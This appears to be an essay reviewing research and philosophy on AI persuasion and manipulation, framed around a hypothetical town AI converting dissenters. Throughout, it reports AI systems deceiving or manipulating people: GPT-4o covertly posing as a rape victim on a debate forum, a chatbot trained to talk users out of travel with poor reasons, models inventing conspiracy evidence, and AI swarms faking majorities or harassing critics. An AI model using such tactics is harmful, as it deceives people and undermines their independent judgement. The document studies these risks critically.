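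Tadepalli's explanation is that AI can win an argument but can't make anyone listen. Simon agrees that attention is hard to get, but thinks changing an existing view is harder still. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI can produce arguments for almost nothing, so much of that $48 to $75 must go on reaching people.

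Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, suspects that AI's ability is also lower than the experiments imply. Linch defines persuasion broadly, including building relationships, capturing attention and creating new ideologies, and guesses that current systems fall between an average person and an average professional. This is a reasonable objection to the comparison with canvassers, who normally have to get a stranger to keep the door open but didn't have to in the experiment. However, they worked under the same easy conditions as the AI, so those conditions alone don't explain why they lost.

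Linch also suggests that experiments may understate what AI can do because researchers usually restrict its behavior. In OpenAI's tests, raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human writers on Change My View, a forum where people invite others to argue with them. When researchers from Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile, sometimes posing as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. So large effects sometimes appear outside paid studies. But people come to that forum to have their views challenged, so the AI again had their attention from the start.

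If the main obstacle is getting people's attention, an AI that the town's residents can't avoid removes it, and effects like those in Hackenburg's experiments become plausible. If changing views that people already hold is harder, or if current AI lacks some broader social skill, making residents go through the AI to get building permits won't solve the problem.

### Policies, values and identities

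Nearly all of this evidence concerns opinions about a policy or a candidate. Hackenburg's participants discussed ten British policies, Velez's discussed UBI, and the people who took the phone calls discussed two kinds of public spending. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) explain in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that this is a limitation because attitudes differ from values. An attitude is about a particular thing, such as UBI, while a value, such as loyalty or ambition, is more abstract and helps a person decide between competing considerations in many situations. They observe that earlier research mostly measured what people think, say or write about a particular issue. A dissenter could change their mind about the town's bridge without changing their values, but could hardly do the same about the town's religion.

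Rahman and colleagues had 200 American adults advise people facing real dilemmas, some of them after a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots were told to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. Compared with people who read a fixed AI-written text, those who talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, especially achievement and power, and less to their obligations to others. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. It almost disappeared on the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

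Deliberate moral persuasion seems to last longer. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from the greatest overall well-being. They had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one or the other. Afterwards the two groups differed by 0.9 to 1 standard deviation in how strongly they leaned towards each way of thinking, and two weeks later they still differed by 0.5 to 0.7. Participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may partly have remembered arguments about those cases. But in a second experiment, the shifts also affected how people judged real social policies, which suggests that participants learned something more general.

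In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that a chatbot made people's moral judgments both stricter and more lenient, but the study is small and its title overstates the results. Fifty-three people rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. Average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for a stricter view, and were 4.7 two weeks later. They fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency, and were 7.0 two weeks later.

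The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, so it always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme answers tend to become less extreme when people are asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. Comparing averages wouldn't reveal this drift, because the control scenarios averaged 5.4, close to the middle. Teng and colleagues say they ruled out this drift with further checks. Even so, people's views on how severely to punish the acts did not change consistently, which would be odd if the conversations had altered their basic values.

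Feminism is a topic on which opinions and identities are harder to separate. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (*The AI's Poker Face*, 2026) studied 616 people, most of whom had spoken to GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The AI had instructions to hold one position or the other, but not to persuade anyone. People moved towards its position in both cases, and further when it was pro-feminist. They also moved in the pro-feminist direction when the AI had no assigned position. An AI in the town could therefore shift opinion towards the views it picked up in training while its operators believed it was neutral. However, the study measured opinion with a single question, so it can't show whether anyone came to see themselves differently.

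Party loyalty may be harder to change. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and AI with earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens learn about an issue and then discuss it together. The polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together on average, but the AI conversations did not.

Strong views may also be harder to change, although the evidence is mixed. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), people with firm opinions on defence spending were more likely to resist the chatbot or move away from its position. Velez and colleagues found that the open conversation had, if anything, a smaller effect on people further from the middle of the scale, but this depended on how they analysed the data.

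None of these experiments followed anyone as they gave up a religion, a political party or a moral outlook. The 48% figure comes from conversations about public policy and probably includes many people who were not very firmly opposed to begin with. If the AI converted 14 of the town's 30 dissenters at that rate, the remaining 16 would tend to be those with the most at stake, and they could be considerably harder to convert.

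## What separates argument from manipulation?

At the conversion rate in Hackenburg's experiments, an AI would win over about 14 of the town's 30 dissenters, but the rate doesn't show how. The 14 may have corrected a mistake if the AI gave them good reasons, but if it frightened them or wore them out, most people would say it had manipulated them and would think less of their agreement. Philosophers have tried for decades to define manipulation, and they disagree even about everyday examples.

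### Four accounts and their awkward cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to persuade her with reasons. Without using force, he could still charm her, exaggerate, play on her fears, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgement or simply nag. People call all of these manipulation, although they don't seem to work the same way.

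One idea is that a manipulator bypasses the target's reason. The clearest case is subliminal advertising as people popularly (and probably wrongly) imagine it, where a message the viewer doesn't notice makes them want a Coke. But Tonya may think about Irving's guilt trip for days, so on a strict reading none of his tactics would count as manipulation. A looser reading, on which any non-rational influence is manipulation, is too broad. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may give a smoker no new information, but they aren't obviously manipulative, and neither is dressing up for a job interview.

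Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits cases where wording influences a choice. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often if the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. The patient thinks hard about the operation without noticing the effect of the phrasing. The definition fits less well when a teenager nags for a new phone, because the parents know exactly what the teenager is doing. A defender can reply that once people see an influence they can weigh it like anything else, so parents who give in have just made a poor decision. That reply is consistent, but it means the definition excludes many of the cases people most readily call manipulation.

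Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. In his account, beliefs ought to be true, attention ought to go to what matters, and emotions ought to fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards, as Iago does to Othello, who ends up with false beliefs and unjustified jealousy. Noggle judges the attempt by the manipulator's own standards, while other philosophers prefer objective ones. The choice matters for the town because an AI that sincerely overrated the dangers of policy B could pass on its fears without manipulating anyone in Noggle's sense. His account also has trouble with peer pressure, since Tonya's friends can tell her they will drop her without tricking her, if they really will.

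Defining manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion makes peer pressure easier to explain. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. Iago is a counterexample to this definition because he can ruin Othello by misdirection without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

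Manipulation can take the form of trickery or pressure, and Noggle proposed in 2025 that both work by inducing a mistake. The tricked person adopts a faulty belief or feeling, while the pressured person acts against their own better judgement. Michael Klenk focuses instead on the influencer, who manipulates by using whatever method is effective without caring whether it reveals any reason for the target to go along. That description fits the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which learned to talk simulated users out of travelling. Its training rewarded it for satisfying users, whether or not the reasons it gave for staying at home, such as the weather in New York, were good ones. Shlomo Cohen thinks the search for a definition is hopeless, and that cases only resemble clear examples of manipulation to a greater or lesser degree.

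### Arguing to agree and arguing to win

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas drew a different line, based on the speaker's aim. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he separated communicative action from strategic action. In communicative action, people look for an agreement that everyone involved could accept for reasons, and they have to defend their claims and give up any they can't defend. In strategic action, people have already settled on a result and try to influence others' decisions to get it, either openly, as in haggling, or secretly, by pretending to want an honest discussion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) quotes his description of an ideal discussion, in which there is "no force except that of the better argument".

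Suppose a dissenter correctly points out that policy A would flood the only road to the school every spring. Someone who wanted to reach agreement with her would reconsider A, while an AI assigned to convert her would look for a more persuasive reply. By this standard, the AIs and human debaters in the persuasion experiments all acted strategically, because researchers had assigned them a side.

Strategic speech need not be manipulative. Lawyers argue for a fixed side, and few people accuse them of manipulating the court merely for doing so. The judge knows that each lawyer represents one side, and hears from the other side too. Strategic speech becomes manipulative when the persuader poses as a neutral adviser. An AI serving the majority could rightly claim to be seeking agreement only if the 30 dissenters could get the policy changed by arguing well. Anyone could check this by counting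 how often that had happened.

### When giving reasons is disrespectful

Most of these accounts treat rational argument as the respectful alternative. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, Tsai (2014) argues that offering someone reasons can itself be paternalistic when the speaker is motivated by distrust of the other person's agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter within that person's own sphere. If a woman has decided to leave her job, for example, a friend might send her three careful articles about unemployment. The articles may be true and useful, but sending them tells her that he doubts she thought about the risk, and it intrudes on a decision that was hers to make.

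Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that rational persuasion can be objectionable but disagrees about why. Harter reads Tsai as saying that it undermines the value of the person's life, while Harter thinks the wrong is acting against the person's will. If Harter is right, a dissenter who has asked the AI to stop can object on those grounds to its next argument, however tactful, while a dissenter who enjoys the debate cannot. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, the paternalism is epistemic, meaning that the persuader interferes in someone's inquiry to improve that person's understanding.

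Keeping quiet can also be disrespectful. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats trying to persuade people as an essential way of recognising that they can reason. If that is right, an AI that imposed policy A without explanation, because it thought the 30 dissenters couldn't follow one, would deny them that recognition.

Tsai's argument applies less easily to the town than to the woman's job, because A affects all 100 residents and the 70 have a right to discuss it. His third condition is more plausible if the AI tries to change a dissenter's religion.

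Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* extends the worry to politics. Its argument concerns beliefs that people keep largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to their family, and that they or those around them also take as a sign of good judgement. Suppose a dissenter opposes A partly because her whole family does. If the AI talks only about the evidence, it is insensitive because it ignores what she would lose by changing her mind. If it tells her that she opposes A because of her family, it insults her judgement. If it instead uses her attachment to her family without mentioning it, perhaps by showing her similar families that have come to accept A, Marshall counts this as manipulation.

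Marshall uses "prima facie" to mean that other considerations can defeat the charge. Fully informed, rational consent can remove the disrespect altogether. Good consequences can justify the persuasion, but the disrespect remains and the persuader may still owe an apology. Marshall, who claims to be "pro-persuasion", also admits that nobody knows what proportion of political beliefs have these features. The argument therefore gives the AI a reason to ask dissenters for consent before trying to persuade them, which some would give.

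### A definition for chatbots

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google, call an AI's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. Both definitions concern the output and its likely effects, so they are more practical for testing a chatbot than Noggle's 1996 account, which would require the tester to decide what the chatbot intends or believes.

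El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. Someone may rationally persuade a parent to give a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to. The outcome is harmful, although the persuader did nothing wrong. Manipulation is a process harm because it damages a person's autonomy, even if the outcome is good. An AI that manipulated the 30 would therefore have harmed them even if A proved to be the better policy. Tsai and Marshall would dispute El-Sayed and colleagues' view that rational persuasion causes no process harm.

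They admit that argument and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good research on exercise and shame a client about their body in the same conversation. They also say that arguments in language the listener can't understand amount to manipulation disguised as reason. They rank techniques by the risk of process harm. Deception and tactics such as fearmongering carry the most risk, followed by building rapport, which includes flattery, and arranging how choices are presented. Personalisation carries the least, because a good argument ought to address the listener's concerns, though it can make the other techniques more effective.

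### An honest investigation

Relevant facts and sound reasons can still mislead. Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, imagines Peter, a politician who uses only honest, evidence-based arguments but shows each voter just the ones likely to work on them. Voters naturally assume he has told them the main things he stands for, but he hasn't. Mitchell compares this to sending a driver to the station without mentioning that the road there is one-way. Peter breaks the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires.

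A persuader who hides nothing can still do surprisingly well, so making Peter show everybody everything might not fix his campaign. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) demonstrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. He chooses the investigation, including which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and the law makes him report its full outcome. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

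Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because 30% is less than one half. A perfect investigation would identify every guilty defendant, and she would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that makes some mistakes. It should always point to guilt when the defendant is guilty, since missing a guilty person would only cost him a conviction. Let x be the share of innocent defendants whom it also points to. When the judge sees a report of guilt, the probability that it is correct is

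0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

The prosecutor wants x to be as large as possible while keeping this at one half or more. That requires 0.7x to be no more than 0.3, so x = 3/7. For 100 defendants, the reports look like this:

| | Report points to guilt | Report points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty. Ignoring the report wouldn't make her more accurate, because when it indicates guilt, conviction and acquittal are equally likely to be right. Her verdicts are correct in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so the investigation has benefited only the prosecutor.

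It is hard to say that the prosecutor manipulated the judge. He didn't hide anything or pressure her, and she reasoned perfectly. She was also right about the odds, since half the people she convicts are guilty, as she believes. Yet he plainly steered her, which he could do because she couldn't order her own investigation.

An AI in the town could do the same with research. Suppose a dissenter thinks there is a 30% chance that A would be good for the town, and would support it at 50%. The AI commissions a study that always favours A if A is good, and favours it three times in seven if it isn't. It publishes the method and the result in full. The study has a 60% chance of converting her, compared with 30% for a perfectly reliable one. Rules against lying and withholding results would not help her. She would need someone else to have a say in which questions the town studies.

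### What a rule against false claims can do

Real listeners are less careful than the judge, and real AIs often make things up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI, which argued either for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these two shifts could have been due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results.

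Participants didn't seem to notice that the AI promoting conspiracies was less accurate than the one arguing against conspiracies. They rated its arguments as stronger, and it raised their trust in AI more, so approval ratings would have favoured the less accurate AI.

The researchers then told the ordinary model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still reduced belief by 11.0 points when arguing against conspiracies, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for them. With this instruction, 5.9% of the claims in its pro-conspiracy arguments were clearly false, compared with 22.8% without it. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was told to argue for a conspiracy, it never really did so. It often began by laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and participants' belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When it did argue for the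 theory, its effect was 64% as large as usual.

This remaining effect suggests that fact-checking may not be enough. Costello and colleagues attribute it to paltering, or misleading people with true statements, for instance by stressing a suspicious detail and leaving out the context. In the first experiment, belief rose by 10.7 points even in the most accurate quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations.

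Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers told people who had talked to the pro-conspiracy AI that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, from researchers who knew what the AI had done and wanted to undo it. A town government that had misled dissenters into supporting A might not arrange a correction. Rebutting false claims would also help less if the AI had used only true ones.

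A truth rule also depends on developers. In the last experiment, four newer models had permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracies anyway and lowered belief by 14.0 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised it by 16 to 23 points.

All the participants began unsure, so the results may not apply to committed believers or sceptics. A bigger difficulty in applying them to the town is that the truth rule gave one side an advantage in the study. Fact-checking found about nine in ten of the conspiracy theories to be false, so the AI had fewer accurate claims to make in their favour. Suppose policy A would close the town's bars at ten o'clock. It may be true both that earlier closing would reduce fights and that bar staff would lose their jobs and everyone else their late evenings. A truth rule would stop the AI from inventing hospital figures,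 but it wouldn't settle whether a quiet street is worth more than a late drink, and an AI limited to true claims could probably argue either side effectively. Costello and colleagues didn't test this sort of dispute.

### Five ways to close the bars

Suppose the AI wants the 30 to accept the ten o'clock closing time. The table applies the four accounts of manipulation to five tactics it might use. Some entries are debatable, especially under "bypasses reason", where the answer depends on how strictly one reads the phrase.

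| Tactic | Bypasses reason? | Hidden? | Trickery? | Pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected truths | No | Yes, if the listener can't tell what is missing | Yes, if the overall picture is misleading | No |
| A flood of claims | Partly | No | If quantity passes for quality | Slightly |
| Appeals fitted to a person's fears | Partly | If the person doesn't know about the fitting | If the fear is exaggerated | Not without a threat |
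| Flattery | Partly | Usually | If the praise is insincere | No |
| Repetition until the listener tires | Not strictly | No | Not on Noggle's 1996 account | Yes |

Habermas's distinction doesn't separate these five tactics from one another. If the AI has already settled on A, all of them are strategic, and so is a flawless argument for A. If the dissenters could still change the policy, he would object to the tactics because they interfere with what might otherwise be a genuine discussion.

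Suppose an AI tells a dissenter only about street fights and never about the jobs. She reasons well about what she hears. El-Sayed and colleagues list this as cherry-picking, one of the techniques with a middling risk. Every argument leaves something out, but the omission is objectionable if the AI leaves out facts that it predicts would change her mind and that she has no reason to suspect exist.

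Using a large number of claims to persuade someone is more troubling, because it seems to be the main source of AI's advantage over human persuaders and most of the accounts give little reason to object to it. If the 37 or so claims in one of Hackenburg's AI conversations were all true and relevant, they would seem to meet El-Sayed's definition of rational persuasion. But a listener who has no time to assess the claims is much like one who can't understand them, and El-Sayed and colleagues count unintelligible argument as manipulation. One way to test for this would be to give the dissenter the same claims in writing, wait a week, and see whether she still agreed.

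Whether an appeal to fear is manipulative depends on how great the danger is. If a man's brother was badly hurt outside a bar, sending him accurate figures on late-night violence is sensible personalisation, because they are relevant to him. Telling him every evening that his son could be next, in a town that has had one stabbing in ten years, is fearmongering. El-Sayed and colleagues place personalisation at the bottom of their ranking and fearmongering at the top, so a tester would have to check the crime figures as well as the message. On the hidden-influence account, even the accurate message is suspect if the man doesn't know that the AI chose it because of his brother.

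Flattery can change someone's position without changing her beliefs about the policy. The AI might tell a dissenter that she is unusually open-minded, and that open-minded people tend to reconsider. If it has no grounds for the compliment, it has deceived her about herself to change her position on the bars. Sincere praise is harder to condemn, and people who like each other often persuade each other this way.

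Repetition is the only one of the five that the pressure account clearly covers. But an AI that repeats good arguments may not be manipulating anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments after hearing that they are unwelcome, and calls this excessive but not manipulative. Harter could still object that the repetition is against the listener's will. Under Noggle's 2025 account, it becomes manipulation if the listener gives in against her better judgement, perhaps because she wants to go to bed at the end of the ninth conversation. She would then vote as the AI wanted while probably still thinking the bars should stay open.

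## What changes when one system argues with everyone at once?

Suppose the AI avoids all five of these tactics. It tells one dissenter how earlier closing would probably affect street fights and bar jobs, answers her questions, and would stop if she asked. She decides she now prefers A. Few people would find much wrong with that conversation. The AI then has a similar one with the other 29 dissenters or, in a large country, with ten million of them on the same evening.

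When one system argues with a whole population, people's judgements stop being independent of each other. Persuasion that is harmless in one conversation can then become harmful, just as a navigation app helps one driver by suggesting a quiet side street but jams the street by suggesting it to everyone. The system can also find out which appeals work and reuse them, keep arguing indefinitely, and hold its position whatever its listeners say.

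### How much a majority's opinion is worth

Apart from fairness, one reason to listen to majorities is that they are often right. The French mathematician Condorcet explained why in 1785 with what people now call the jury theorem. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and every voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing correctly. If they decide independently, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 63% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84%, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9%.

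This works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If everyone has listened to the same adviser, many of them will make the same mistake, and it won't cancel. Statisticians describe this with the correlation r between two people's judgements, which is 0 if one person's error reveals nothing about another's and 1 if everybody always errs together. The average of n independent judgements has a variance (a measure of its random error) of v/n, where v is the variance of one judgement. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). A smaller group of independent people would have the same random error if its size were

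effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 1,000 people and r = 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. At the same correlation, a country of 50 million is also equivalent to about 10 independent people. If each of them is right 55% of the time, the majority is right only about 63% of the time.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally reliable and that every pair of people is equally correlated, which isn't true of real families and parties. It also describes the random error of an average, so using it to estimate the effective size of Condorcet's jury is an approximation. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since the real value would depend on the AI and the question. The jury theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, and whether a quiet street is worth more than a late drink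 may not have one. If an AI misled people so badly that each was right less than half the time, adding more independent voters would make the majority more likely to be wrong.

A shared adviser can also make people better informed. If everyone follows an AI that is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. That is better than a single voter who is right 55% of the time, but worse than the majority of 1,001 such voters who decide independently. An observer also learns nothing from the vote except what the AI recommended.

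Suppose that in the town, A and B are equally likely at first to be the better policy, and each resident independently has a 55% chance of being right. Every vote for A multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.55/0.45, and every vote for B divides them by the same amount. A vote of 70 to 30 for A therefore puts the odds at about 3,000 to 1. If the AI then converts 14 dissenters to A, someone who mistakes the new count of 84 to 16 for independent judgement will put the odds at about 840,000 to 1. But if the AI could have converted people to B just as easily, the odds are still about 3,000 to 1. If good policies are somewhat easier to argue for, the 14 conversions are some evidence for A, but weaker evidence than 14 people changing their minds independently.

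Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, list "correlation neglect" among the obstacles to good public discussion online, meaning that people treat related sources as independent and become overconfident. A dissenter who hears the case for A from ten neighbours may think she has heard ten independent opinions, even if the neighbours all got it from the same AI.

An AI can shift a group's opinion without arguing with anyone, by altering the messages people send each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a biased AI that does this and finds that its bias grows as people form their opinions together. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose each person's opinion is one fifth their own original view and four fifths the average of what they hear, and the AI shifts every message one point towards position A. People's shifted opinions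 go into their next messages, which the AI shifts again. If s is the original average opinion and x is the average once opinions settle, then x = 0.2s + 0.8(x + 1), which gives x = s + 4. A one-point bias in each message has moved the average opinion four points.

Newspapers, churches and parties made people's judgements correlate for centuries before AI. But a free country usually has several of them, and their mistakes partly cancel out.

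### Practice and patience

By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 10,000 conversations with each argument to tell whether one converts 48% of opponents and another converts 50%. A canvasser who has ten conversations a day would need more than five years to test both. An AI that talks to ten million dissenters can run the test on the first 0.2% of them and use the better argument on the rest, converting nearly 200,000 more people than it would with the weaker one. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that networks of AI-controlled accounts might run millions of such comparisons and spread the winning versions at machine speed.

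The town's AI couldn't learn much from 30 dissenters, but it could bring in arguments that had worked elsewhere. Each dissenter could judge the one argument she heard on its merits, but she wouldn't see the ones the AI had dropped for converting fewer people, and some of those may have been fairer to B. Testing wouldn't necessarily remove falsehoods either, since Hackenburg's listeners hardly noticed them. Human campaigns also test their slogans, but their volunteers forget the script, get into real conversations and sometimes say what they think.

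An AI can also keep trying long after human volunteers would stop. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that some people wear out anyone who talks to them, so the conversation ends early, whereas an AI has "unlimited social stamina". It also notes that months may pass before a doctor can again encourage a patient to exercise, while an AI can follow up far more cheaply. Many dissenters have probably kept their views because others got tired of arguing with them. Suppose a stubborn dissenter has only a 5% chance of giving way in any conversation, and the AI talks to him once a week. If every conversation were a fresh chance and conversions lasted, the AI would have a 93% chance of converting him within a year. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, because someone who has resisted 20 times will probably resist the twenty-first, and many conversions fade. But a human campaign would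 rarely continue long enough to find out whether he would give way.

### Why argue with a machine?

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino and a co-author, 2026) reports a series of experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to another participant and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to persuade them of the opposite of their original view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

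People arguing with an AI disagreed openly less often than people arguing with a human, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino thinks this explains why the AI persuaded them more. Someone who says morning exercise gives them energy, and then has to answer an objection, must come up with another reason, which strengthens their original opinion. People enjoy changing somebody's mind, but in pilot studies they rated AI as less persuadable than humans. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded, so arguing with it seemed pointless.

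Three variations support this explanation. When the researchers told participants that the AI could change its position, the participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when it sent a one-way message, which participants couldn't answer whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI.

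The effect may not apply to every subject. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports an experiment in which belief changed whether or not people thought they were talking to a machine. Perhaps a conversation about a conspiracy theory depends more on evidence and less on defending a preference, though nobody seems to have tested this. Hackenburg's participants didn't know what they were talking to, so the label probably explains little of the AI's lead over the debaters.

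An AI with an assigned position rarely concedes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders conceded in 4.0% of conversations, but human persuaders did so in only 6.4%. The method of classifying concessions was only moderately reliable, so the two may hardly differ. An AI without an assigned side can also resist changing its answer. According to MIT Sloan, when consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a model's answer to a business problem, it argued harder for that answer the more they pushed.

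A concession also has different consequences. If a dissenter convinces a canvasser that A would ruin the bar staff, the campaign may lose a volunteer, and the other volunteers may hear why. If she gets the AI to concede, it can immediately go on making the same case for A to everyone else. The town could change this by sending good objections to someone who can amend A. Tomaino's results suggest that if the AI then truthfully told dissenters they might change the policy, they would argue back more and it would convert fewer of them.

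### Real converts and invented neighbours

The 14 dissenters whom the AI converts really want A. A pollster could interview them, and they would vote for A in a secret ballot. The AI could instead create 200 imaginary residents who support A in the town's online forum. The forum would then show 270 people for A and 30 for B, or 90% support, although nobody had changed their mind. Checking identities would expose this simulated majority but would reveal nothing odd about the 14 converts.

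Schroeder and colleagues are mainly concerned with simulated majorities. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work on several platforms. Such a swarm could introduce an opinion into many separate communities and "like" its own posts until the opinion seemed popular with all sides. People take their views partly from those around them, so some would come to hold the opinion sincerely.

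A small experiment supports that last step. In Sasaki (2025), *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, people had text conversations with two AI agents, one that tried to persuade them and one that played a fellow listener. People changed their attitudes more when the fake listener was persuaded than when it held out, and they were most likely to accept the argument at the moment the fake listener did. A town AI could give every dissenter a companion who was just as doubtful about A at first and was slowly persuaded.

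Swarms could also silence dissenters. Schroeder and colleagues describe thousands of AI personas harassing a politician or journalist in what looks like spontaneous public anger, until the target withdraws from public life. Observers would then see less dissent, even though the target had not changed their mind.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that most of this is a forecast. They note that in the human-run Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, describes full swarm capabilities as still emerging and AI working alongside people with local knowledge as the likelier threat for now. Tadepalli looked for AI persuasion outside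 experiments and found no convincing evidence of it, though a good swarm would be hard to detect.

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms look for suspicious coordination between accounts rather than judge whether posts are true. This avoids appointing someone to decide what is true, but it doesn't protect against an AI that openly talks to real people. They also warn that politicians may not want to restrict tools that help their own campaigns. A town government might be similarly reluctant to act against 200 fake accounts that support it.

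### The Habermas Machine

One AI can also talk to everybody without taking a side. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that looks for a statement a whole group can endorse. The system is named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher who distinguished arguing to reach agreement from arguing to win.

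About five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings like votes in an election, using a counting method that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce new drafts, and the participants vote again. One question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other.

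In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and were promised a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first ones, and not merely because the revisions came later.

Opinions moved toward agreement in a study by Tessler and colleagues, although nobody had trained the system to change them. The study measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, roughly what would happen if one person in 25 switched to the larger side. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't rise when people only read each other's opinions. It did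 seem to rise in rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be the method of mediation more than the AI.

The treatment of minorities is particularly relevant to the town. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group, and an analysis of the wording gave its opinions a weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36 in the final statement, more than the minority's share of the group. Even so, the majority grew more often than the minority, in 29% to 32% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%. Perhaps dissenters find it easier to join a majority that has visibly listened to them.

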